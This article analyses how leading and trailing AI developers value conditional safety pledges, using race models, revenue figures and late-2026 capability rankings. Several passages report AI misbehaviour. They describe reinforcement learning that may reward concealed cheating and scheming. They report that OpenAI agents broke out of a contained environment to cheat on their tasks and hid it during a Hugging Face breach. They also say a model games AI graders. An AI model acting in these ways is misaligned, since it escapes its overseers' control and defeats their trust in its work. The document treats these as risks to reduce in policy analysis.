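# How leading and trailing AI developers value costly conditional safety pledges

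## What is a conditional safety pledge, and who is ahead or behind today?

A conditional safety pledge is a promise by an AI developer to adopt a costly safety practice if its rivals adopt it too. Suppose several developers consider the same pledge, and the practice would set each of them back by three months. They are still unlikely to value the pledge alike, because one of them is ahead and the others are behind. The leading developer has a lead to lose, while a rule that slows everybody may take away the others' chance of catching up. It is not obvious which of them would sign more readily. The question became practical in September 2026, when the heads of rival American labs called for slower development, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* recounts.

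The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time. Every other developer is a laggard, even one that trails by only a few weeks or months. The lead is the time a laggard would need to reach the leader's present capability, and the capability penalty of a safety practice is the progress a developer gives up by adopting it. Both are measured in months. Suppose a leader is two months ahead of its rival and a safety practice carries a three-month penalty. If only the leader adopts the practice, it ends up one month behind. If both adopt it, the leader keeps its two-month lead.

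### Pledges, thresholds and the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the safety promises that AI companies had published by 2024 were closer to unilateral restraint, which means adopting a safety practice whatever rivals do, than to a pledge conditional on what rivals do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes them as commitments that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if the protections are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Because the condition concerns the developer's own model, a developer that followed such a commitment literally would delay its model even if a competitor went ahead.

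That second condition appeals to the companies because of how they see their situation. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Game theorists analyze such situations with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Let u_A(a, b) be what developer A gets when A chooses a and B chooses b. The pair (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every alternative a, and the matching condition holds for B. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer gets 1 if neither adopts the practice and 2 if both do. If only one adopts it, that developer gets 0 and the other, which can then pull ahead, gets 3. A does better by skipping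 the practice whatever B does, because A gets 3 instead of 2 if B adopts it and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to skip the practice, although both would get more if both adopted it.

Under a conditional pledge, each developer chooses whether to sign, and neither has to adopt the practice unless both sign. Each gets 2 if both sign and 1 otherwise. Signing cannot hurt, and once both have signed neither gains by withdrawing, so mutual signing is an equilibrium. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because a lone signature changes nothing. Two developers that would both welcome the deal can therefore fail to reach it because each expects the other to refuse. These payoffs also assume that signatories keep their word, since a developer that signs and then secretly skips the practice again gets 3.

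A further assumption, and the most important one for leaders and laggards, is that both players have the same payoffs. Suppose one developer values the joint slowdown at 0.5 instead of 2. It prefers the unrestrained race, which gives it 1, and will refuse to sign even if it trusts its rival completely. Assurance only addresses the fear that a rival will cheat, so it won't persuade a developer that dislikes the deal itself.

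A pledge among more than two developers needs a participation threshold, the set or number of signatories required before it takes effect. The threshold may name specific companies or require, for example, any four of the largest six. Signatories have no obligations until it is met, so a developer gives up little by signing early. A demanding threshold keeps outsiders from overtaking the signatories, but it lets any company on the list block the pledge as a holdout (a developer that declines although others would sign). A less demanding threshold is easier to meet but leaves more rivals unconstrained.

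### A costly practice: training that makes scheming less likely

Developers might, for example, pledge to make training choices meant to reduce scheming, where a model hides its real aims while appearing to comply. These choices concern reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward whatever scored well.

Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, particularly on long tasks that they carry out by themselves. But it reinforces whatever satisfies the grader, which is not always what the developer wanted. A model that passes a test without doing the work gets the same score as one that does it. If the grader penalizes the tricks it detects, undetected tricks score higher, so training could favor concealment without anybody intending it. A developer worried about this could remove the tasks on which cheating raises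 the score, or could do less reinforcement learning overall and accept a weaker model.

Events in 2026 gave reason to take this concern seriously. Over the summer, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI had effectively lost control of the agents, which broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. He also warned of reward hacking, or collecting the score without doing the intended task. The Hugging Face breach is closer to scheming, since it involved concealment. However, neither the breach nor a commentator's verdict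 on a new model is a controlled experiment that isolates reinforcement learning as the cause.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the basic argument for why a developer would accept a penalty for a safety pledge. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates the ability to build new levels of capability safely from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety needs it. Safety work takes time. If researchers cannot make the next generation of models safe in the time a competitor's schedule allows, somebody has to slow down, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Carlsmith adds that restraint on algorithms is harder to monitor than restraint on computing power. A pledge about training methods is hard to monitor for this reason, since outsiders can count chips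 in a data center far more easily than they can see which tasks a company removed from its training.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the penalty's size. A good one would compare two versions of a frontier model trained with the same computing power, only one of which went through the suspect training. The available evidence is indirect. *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Google's figures for its October model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a command line, the rate of successful cheating fell to 0.0% and the rate of attempts to 0.4%. Serious misalignment alerts in Google's internal coding environment fell by almost 80%. Carbon was also much more capable than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, so a developer can reduce cheating and raise capability in the same release. The penalty is the difference between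 Carbon's score and what it would have scored if Google had spent no effort on reducing cheating, which these figures cannot show. It could be close to zero, or large but hidden by other improvements.

The three-month delay is therefore an assumption, and so is making it the same for every developer, since a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would presumably give up more than one that does not. Assuming the same delay is still useful because any difference in how developers value the pledge must then come from whether they are ahead or behind.

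### The order of developers in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic leads with Claude Fable 5.2 (max), which was released in November and scores 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI is second with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores five points more than GPT-6 Astra, or about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google is third with Gemini 4 Neon, which scores 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

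This order is only weeks old. In September Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points each, as Artificial Analysis reported when it revised the index that month. Google's best model stood 12 points lower until September 30, when Gemini 4 Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra, a result that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described as Google's return to the top three labs. On October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone with 58. It led for one day. Carbon took first place with 59 on October 28, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and by November 17 Fable 5.2 had taken it back for Anthropic. (Scores from before and after October 27 are not comparable. Argon's fell from 53 to 50 with the change of version.)

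First place changed hands twice between the start of October and the start of December, after a period when no developer held it alone. Google went from outside the top three to first and then to third in about seven weeks. Companies would probably need longer than that to negotiate a serious pledge, so a developer at the top of this table cannot be confident of still leading when the pledge takes effect. The turnover is also a problem for thresholds that name companies, since a list of the top three labs from mid-September would have left Google out.

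The order also depends on the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the same two models top the separate capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. On coding agents, Artificial Analysis scored Neon at 59 and Fable 5.2 at 58. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each find a respectable measure on which it is ahead. It seems safest to treat them as a leader and two close seconds, and the leader may change.

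The next group, mostly Chinese companies, is further back. These companies also make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In the October version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 46 points. This was 12 points behind the leader, though Kimi came first among all models on one of the nine evaluations, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. The best models that people could download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32.

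Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about 3 to 10 months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. That is about two points a month, which suggests a rough way to convert a measured loss of capability into months of delay. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Artificial Analysis scores, put the gap at 3.4 months in June, down from almost ten months at the end of 2024. *How far behind are open models?* used data from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions. On private benchmarks they were 8 to 10 months behind, and the gap had been growing since January 2025.

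The private figure is probably the better guide to general capability, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The October revision of the index is consistent with this. It moved most of the weight to evaluations with private questions or answers, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although the new tests were also harder in other ways. Resources differ even more than scores. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

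These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers have stronger ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra guardrails for public use. Those guardrails sent about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly scientific questions, to an older and weaker model, so the published score was for a partly restricted product. Google's Carbon topped the index while only selected users had access to it. Models still in training do not appear in any ranking. A developer considering a pledge knows its own unreleased work but must guess at its competitors', so two companies may both believe they are ahead, or both believe they are behind.

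## What does the same delay cost a leader and a laggard?

Suppose for now that everyone knows the order of developers and the gaps between them. An invented example with three developers, A, B and C, shows how differently the same delay can affect them. A leads B by 3 months, and B leads C by 9. A safety practice delays any developer that adopts it by 5 months. Yearly profits depend only on rank: $60 billion for first place, $25 billion for second and $15 billion for third.

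If A adopts the practice alone, it ends up 2 months behind B. Its yearly profits fall from 60 to 25, and B gains the 35 that A loses. If B adopts alone, it falls from 3 months behind A to 8, but it is still second, 4 months ahead of C, and still earns 25. C is already last, so it can't drop in rank by adopting alone. If all three adopt, the gaps and profits don't change.

With a 10-month penalty, A still drops to second if it adopts alone. But if B adopts alone, it now finishes one month behind C, and its profits fall from 25 to 15. With a 5-month penalty and an 8-month lead over B, A can adopt alone, finish 3 months ahead and lose nothing.

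| Yearly profit lost by the adopter | A adopts alone | B adopts alone | C adopts alone | All adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads B by 3 months, penalty 5 months | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A leads B by 3 months, penalty 10 months | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A leads B by 8 months, penalty 5 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why a thin lead matters

A developer that adopts the practice loses its place only to rivals that do not adopt it and that trail it by less than the penalty. Let L(i, j) be developer i's lead over developer j, and let d be the penalty. If only i adopts, its lead shrinks to L(i, j) − d, and j moves ahead if L(i, j) < d. If both adopt, the penalties cancel. If k rivals pass a developer in place r, it falls to place r + k. With a penalty of 13 months, for example, B and C would both pass A, and A would lose 45.

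The condition in a conditional pledge is worth a developer's loss from adopting alone minus its loss when rivals adopt too. In the first case, this is 35 for A and zero for B and C. With an 8-month lead, it is zero for A as well. The condition is therefore worth most to a leader with a small lead, which has the most profit at stake and a rival close enough to take it.

The rule also shows whose promise a developer needs. With a 5-month penalty, A needs only B's promise, because C is too far back to pass either of them. With a 10-month penalty, B needs C's promise as well, so A's deal with B depends on a company that is no threat to A.

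First place has changed hands so often that the frontier of late 2026 looks more like the 3-month case than the 8-month one. It is harder to judge whether a close second that accepted a 5-month delay alone would fall behind a Chinese developer. It could if the lowest estimates of the gap to the best open-weight models are right, but it probably would not if the highest are.

Five months is a large penalty by at least one measure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models labs racing through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. In the calibration Gan uses, a lab that halves the share of its computing power going to capability research finishes only about 4 months later, because computing power keeps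 growing and the slower lab does its later research with more of it.

The example also treats the penalty as a single delay, but an ongoing slowdown would eventually erase even a comfortable lead. If a practice slowed A by a fifth for as long as A followed it, A would lose a 3-month lead in 15 months and an 8-month lead in 40.

### Rank and revenue

The profits by rank are the crudest part of the example. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $81 billion. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Revenue is not profit, but these figures are far closer together than the example's 60 and 25. If A and B earned 81 and 70 and traded places, A would lose 11 a year instead of 35.

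Customers also don't leave on the day a rival's model takes first place. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes this to switching costs. It cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can change models easily. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there (the units of text that models process and companies bill for). Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, while open models with about 90% of their performance cost $0.23. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the same marketplace, interprets the heavy use of expensive models as a preference for quality and reliability.

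If customers pay extra for the best model, A loses a lot of income when B overtakes it. If they pay extra to avoid the trouble of switching, A keeps much of its income for a while. Some customers switch anyway. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

Delay can also cost a developer money even if the ranking stays the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Under a joint delay, A no longer has to fear that B will pull ahead, but A's better models still arrive later. That could be expensive at present growth rates. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

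Suppose that the profits of A, B and C would triple every year as their models improved. A joint delay of 5 months would then leave each of them, on any given date, about 37% below where it would otherwise have been. On profits of 60, 25 and 15, the shortfall is about 22 for A, 9 for B and 5.5 for C. The leader loses the most money, although all three lose the same fraction. These estimates are probably too high, because part of the growth comes from new customers taking up existing models, which You and Bye expect to continue for a while even if progress stopped.

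A leader may also have large bills to pay during a delay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030.

Some safety practices might reduce a developer's revenue without delaying its progress. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking computing power for extra safety research from capability research with taking it from serving customers. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline scenario, doing so early in the takeoff period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. A developer that did this would keep its technical lead, though it might lose customers.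 A pledge to cut back reinforcement learning does not allow this option, because the safety measure is itself a cut in capability training.

### The chance of a larger prize

Developers may care less about this year's profits than about commercial leadership once AI can do most research. Gan treats this as a contest in which a head start improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing victory. Lab i's chance of winning is

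p_i = e^(−κT_i) / Σ_j e^(−κT_j)

where T_i is the month in which lab i reaches the end of the takeoff period and κ measures how much arriving early helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Gan solves the model for labs in equal positions, so applying the formula to A, B and C goes a step beyond the paper. It gives A a 45% chance of the prize, B 36% and C 18%. If all three adopt the practice these chances stay the same, because only differences in arrival dates matter. Adopting alone is costly for everyone:

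| Loss from adopting alone, penalty 5 months | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit by rank | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the prize, κ = 0.075 | 9 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| Chance of the prize, κ = 0.5 | 55 points | 16 points | 0.2 points |

With Gan's κ, B loses almost as much as A, although B keeps its rank. C loses more than a quarter of its chance, compared with a fifth for A. A laggard that values the later prize therefore also has a reason to insist on a condition. This reason does not appear in the profits by rank.

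The last row shows how sensitive the result is to κ. When arriving first is close to decisive, most of the loss falls on A, and C loses almost nothing because it had almost no chance to begin with. Gan chose the value of κ at which racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, rather than measuring it in any market. Nobody can say with much confidence which row is closer to the truth.

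### A disaster that hits everyone

The benefit of the practice is a lower risk of disaster, and developers acknowledge that risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A disaster that ended the whole industry would cost the leader the most profit. But C's employees would presumably mind the disaster as much as A's, and C has less profit to weigh against that harm.

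A developer that slows down alone gets only part of this benefit. In Gan's scenario with three labs, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if all three race and 6% if all three adopt the research share that is best for them jointly. If only one does, its rivals slow down a little and the probability drops to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the full reduction. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

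Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes the harsher assumption that the risk depends entirely on the least careful developer. Taking more care than that developer does not reduce the risk, and it lowers the chance of winning. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes), all developers choose the same level of care, even if they value victory differently. The one that values winning most determines how much care the others can sustain. One company desperate to win would hold all three to a low standard, wherever it stands in the ranking.

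*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a catastrophe that hits every player does not affect the decision about when to deploy, so even a very large one does not deter racing. This seems too strong for a developer whose own speed adds to the danger, as it does in Gan's model. It is more plausible for a developer that expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway. A conditional pledge could change that developer's decision, because signing it would affect what the rival does.

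*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the most direct account of why companies might want a rule that binds everyone. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

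Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for each of them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources reduce the risk of doom because firms spend enough of them on safety, even though they also reach AGI sooner. With more firms than that, extra resources increase the risk.

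A constraint shared by all firms helps because it relieves each one of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a company calling for industry-wide regulation may be acting out of self-interest rather than public spirit. The same reasoning explains how executives can warn about AI while investing billions in it.

Unilateral restraint can also work in the model. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Whether A needs a conditional pledge at all depends partly on which response is more realistic.

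These models also disagree about the number of competitors. In Polborn's 2025 model, two rivals can be the most reckless number, and adding more makes the race safer. More importantly, the Chicago results concern the number of firms and their resources, and don't distinguish the leader from the firms behind it. They explain why a common rule could appeal to every developer, but don't show that it would appeal to A and B equally. Its appeal differs by rank, because B would gain 35 a year if A slowed down alone but gains nothing if both do.

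### When a laggard has a lot to lose

A delay seems to cost the laggard little as long as profits depend on current rank and the next rival is far behind. The laggard may even benefit from entering later. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms can have a reason to delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

The values change if the laggard is short of cash. Suppose C earns nothing and has enough of its investors' money to last 18 months. Its next model is due in 15 months, and if the model is good, C can raise more. A 5-month delay would push the release to month 20, after C has gone out of business. C would have no more cash if A and B delayed too, so the condition that is worth 35 to A is worth almost nothing to C.

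The delay is also costly for a laggard that is catching up. Suppose B gains one month on A every four months, so it would draw level after a year and then pull ahead. If everybody is delayed by five months, B doesn't draw level until month 17. B loses five months of first-place profits, or about 15, and A keeps them. Comparing only their ranks on the day of signing would show no loss for either.

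Anthropic was recently in roughly B's position. You and Bye report that its run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, when OpenAI was the larger company, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration may have come from coding agents that crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, an industry-wide delay that year would have cost Anthropic a great deal of money without lowering its rank.

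A laggard has the most to lose if second place is worth very little and it can win only by overtaking. A pledge that only delayed everyone would preserve whatever chance it had, but a pledge to give up risky training methods might rule out the methods it hoped to use to catch up. A developer in that position may prefer to gamble with safety, as the laggard does in some race models and as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests people do.

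## Is the developer in front or the one behind more willing to give up speed?

Comparing ranks and revenues shows how much a delay hurts a developer that has already adopted a safety practice. Race models start before adoption, when each developer chooses how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. In most of these models, the leader is more willing to slow down because it can give up some of its lead for safety, while a laggard that slows down loses its best chance of winning. The models disagree about how willing laggards are when they are far behind, and about whether one side achieves anything by slowing down alone.

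### Paying for safety out of a lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

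A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage over the losers, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Losing this way is as bad as a disaster if W is 1, and 40% as bad if W is 0.4.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the second team wins with safety s₂, it can expect s₂. If it loses, it can expect (1 − W) × s_top, where s_top is the leader's safety. It will keep cutting its own safety to win until the two are equal, at s₂ = (1 − W) × s_top. The leader only has to match the score of a rival that has cut that far, so it can afford s_top = Δ + s₂. Combining the two equations gives

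s_top = Δ / W, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and W at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the second team chooses 0.1. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution and still wins. The leader is always at least as careful as the second team, but how careful it can be without losing depends on how much safety the second team is willing to give up.

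The model contains no pledges, but its payoffs show what one would be worth to each team. If both teams promised full safety and kept the promise, the leader would win and get 1, and the laggard would get 1 − W. In the example, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.5, so the leader would gain twice as much. If W were 1, the laggard would gain nothing, because it would be certain to lose under the pledge.

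Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They assumed n teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, where a high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following risks for two teams:

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses (at most 1) | Disaster risk, W = 1, μ = 2 | Disaster risk, W = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (nW) | 0% | 50% |
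| Only its own, x | x / (W(n − 1) + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | Δ / W for the leader | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners would help it. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones are more careful. When they also learn each other's, the danger comes from close races. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on W and μ.

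This suggests asking developers to commit before they know whether they will be ahead or behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested a related idea by letting firms in Armstrong's model promise to donate much of any enormous profits from AI. The promise makes winning less valuable and corner-cutting less tempting. Firms that promised early rarely wanted to withdraw after learning everyone's capabilities.

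### Four thresholds for a pause

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, and no disaster can be worse than the worst defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. It models two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses chooses maximum safety (s = 1) and can still win, though its odds are worse if its rival races. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time (s = 0.85), a figure based loosely on surveys of AI experts.

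If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp is the exponential function and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. When σ is tiny the leader almost always wins, and when it is large the race is close to a coin toss. Racing against a paused rival is worth 1 − s, or 0.15, of extra capability. A safe win pays 1, a safe loss pays 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both sides C. There is no upper limit on C, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.

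With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.1, the penalty for pausing alone is larger than the lead, as it was for A with a 3-month lead over B. The leader wins 73% of the time if both states pause or both race, 92% if it races alone and 38% if it pauses alone.

Now consider the laggard's choice when the leader pauses. If the laggard pauses too, it wins 27% of the time, always safely. If it races, it wins 62% of the time, but 15% of those wins are catastrophes. That leaves a 53% chance of a safe win and a 9% chance of catastrophe. Racing gains it 26 points of safe winning for 9.3 points of catastrophe, which is a good trade unless a catastrophe costs at least 2.8 times what the prize is worth. The other thresholds come from the same division, done before rounding:

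| Who is choosing | Safe wins gained by racing | Catastrophe risk added by racing | Pauses once C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 5.4 points | 13.9 points | 0.39 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 26.0 points | 9.3 points | 2.8 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 24.4 points | 5.7 points | 4.3 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 15.3 points | 1.1 points | 13.4 |

A leader that races against a paused laggard adds a lot of risk and gains little, because it would probably have won anyway. By contrast, a laggard that holds back against a racing leader removes only about one percentage point of risk, because the leader will probably win and bring its own 15% risk.

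C can also be read as a measure of how much risk a player will accept. With W = 1 and a safe defeat worth 0, a player with C = 2.8 would rather gamble on victory than accept a safe defeat as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 26%. For C = 0.39, the limit is 72%. The leader would keep to a mutual pause even if it were reckless enough to accept a risk that high.

Roussel and colleagues give general formulas for the thresholds. Let q be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A player pauses when

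C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1, if the rival pauses, and

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1, if the rival races.

The formulas are the same for both players except for the value of q, the probability of losing, which is 0.27 for the leader and 0.73 for the laggard. The player more likely to lose therefore always has to fear catastrophe more than its rival does before it will pause.

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, both sides race and no other outcome is stable. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so each side pauses if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any promise. The formulas put the boundaries here when W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

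| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | never | never | C below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Assurance about the rival's choice determines the outcome only in Trust. The range of C that produces Trust is widest in a tie and disappears at a lead of about 0.13. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so it gains nothing from the condition, as was true of A with an 8-month lead. Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with near-parity. By their formulas, it is hardest to escape at a small lead, since the cost of catastrophe needed to escape it rises from 1.6 in a tie to 3.1 at a lead of 0.13.

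These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. At a lead of 0.1, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold against a paused leader from 2.8 to 1.65. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces it to 1.2, because cutting corners then improves the odds less. The leader's threshold remains below the laggard's in both cases.

### A laggard that would sign but might cheat

A promise from the rival makes both developers more willing to pause, lowering the leader's threshold for C from 4.3 to 0.39 and the laggard's from 13.4 to 2.8. If C is between 0.39 and 2.8, the leader would honor a mutual pause and the laggard would break it. This seems to contradict the idea that laggards lose little by joining because a joint delay doesn't change their rank. A laggard that honors the pause keeps its rank but gives up the chance to overtake a leader that has slowed down.

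A simpler model from the research organization RAND gives the same ordering. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two identical countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated path. The first to reach AGI gets V₁ and the other gets V₂. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Mutual restraint is stable only if

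c > (0.5 − x) × (V₁ − V₂).

The right-hand side is the extra chance of winning from acceleration multiplied by the value of winning. If it is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Identical countries have no leader or laggard to compare, but when countries are unequal, acceleration can raise their chances of winning by different amounts. With the odds from Roussel's example, it adds 19 percentage points to the leader's chance and 35 to the laggard's. If the value of winning, V₁ − V₂, is 1, the leader keeps to the baseline once c exceeds 0.19, and the laggard only once c exceeds 0.35.

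In the RAND model, neither country slows down alone, however large c is. Both bear c in full as soon as either one accelerates, so slowing down alone doesn't reduce the risk. In Roussel's model it does, because a careful player might still win.

All of these thresholds measure the temptation to cheat, but a developer deciding whether to sign an enforceable pledge must consider whether it prefers both sides pausing to both sides racing. Its chance of winning is the same either way, and pausing removes the 15% risk of catastrophe. In Roussel's model with W = 1, each side's gain from a mutual pause is 0.15 × (its chance of winning + C). The leader gains 0.26 and the laggard 0.19 if C is 1, or 1.61 and 1.54 if C is 10. Both gains are positive for any C, including zero.

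Laggards lose little by joining a pledge if it is enforceable and the alternative is an open race. If the pledge rests on trust, the laggard's promise is less reliable than the leader's, and the leader has more need to monitor the laggard than the reverse. This is a problem for a pledge about training methods, which outsiders can hardly observe.

A laggard may refuse even an enforceable pledge if it expects the leader to pause regardless, because it does better racing against a paused leader than pausing too. This happens at a lead of 0.3 when C is below 3.9. The leader could threaten to race unless the laggard signs, but the laggard would have no reason to believe the threat.

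### When a laggard gives up

Roussel's formulas imply that a laggard never becomes harmless by falling behind. Its threshold against a paused leader climbs toward 4.2 as its chance of winning shrinks. Racing still multiplies that small chance more than fourfold, and the added risk of catastrophe stays small too, because only a winner can cause one.

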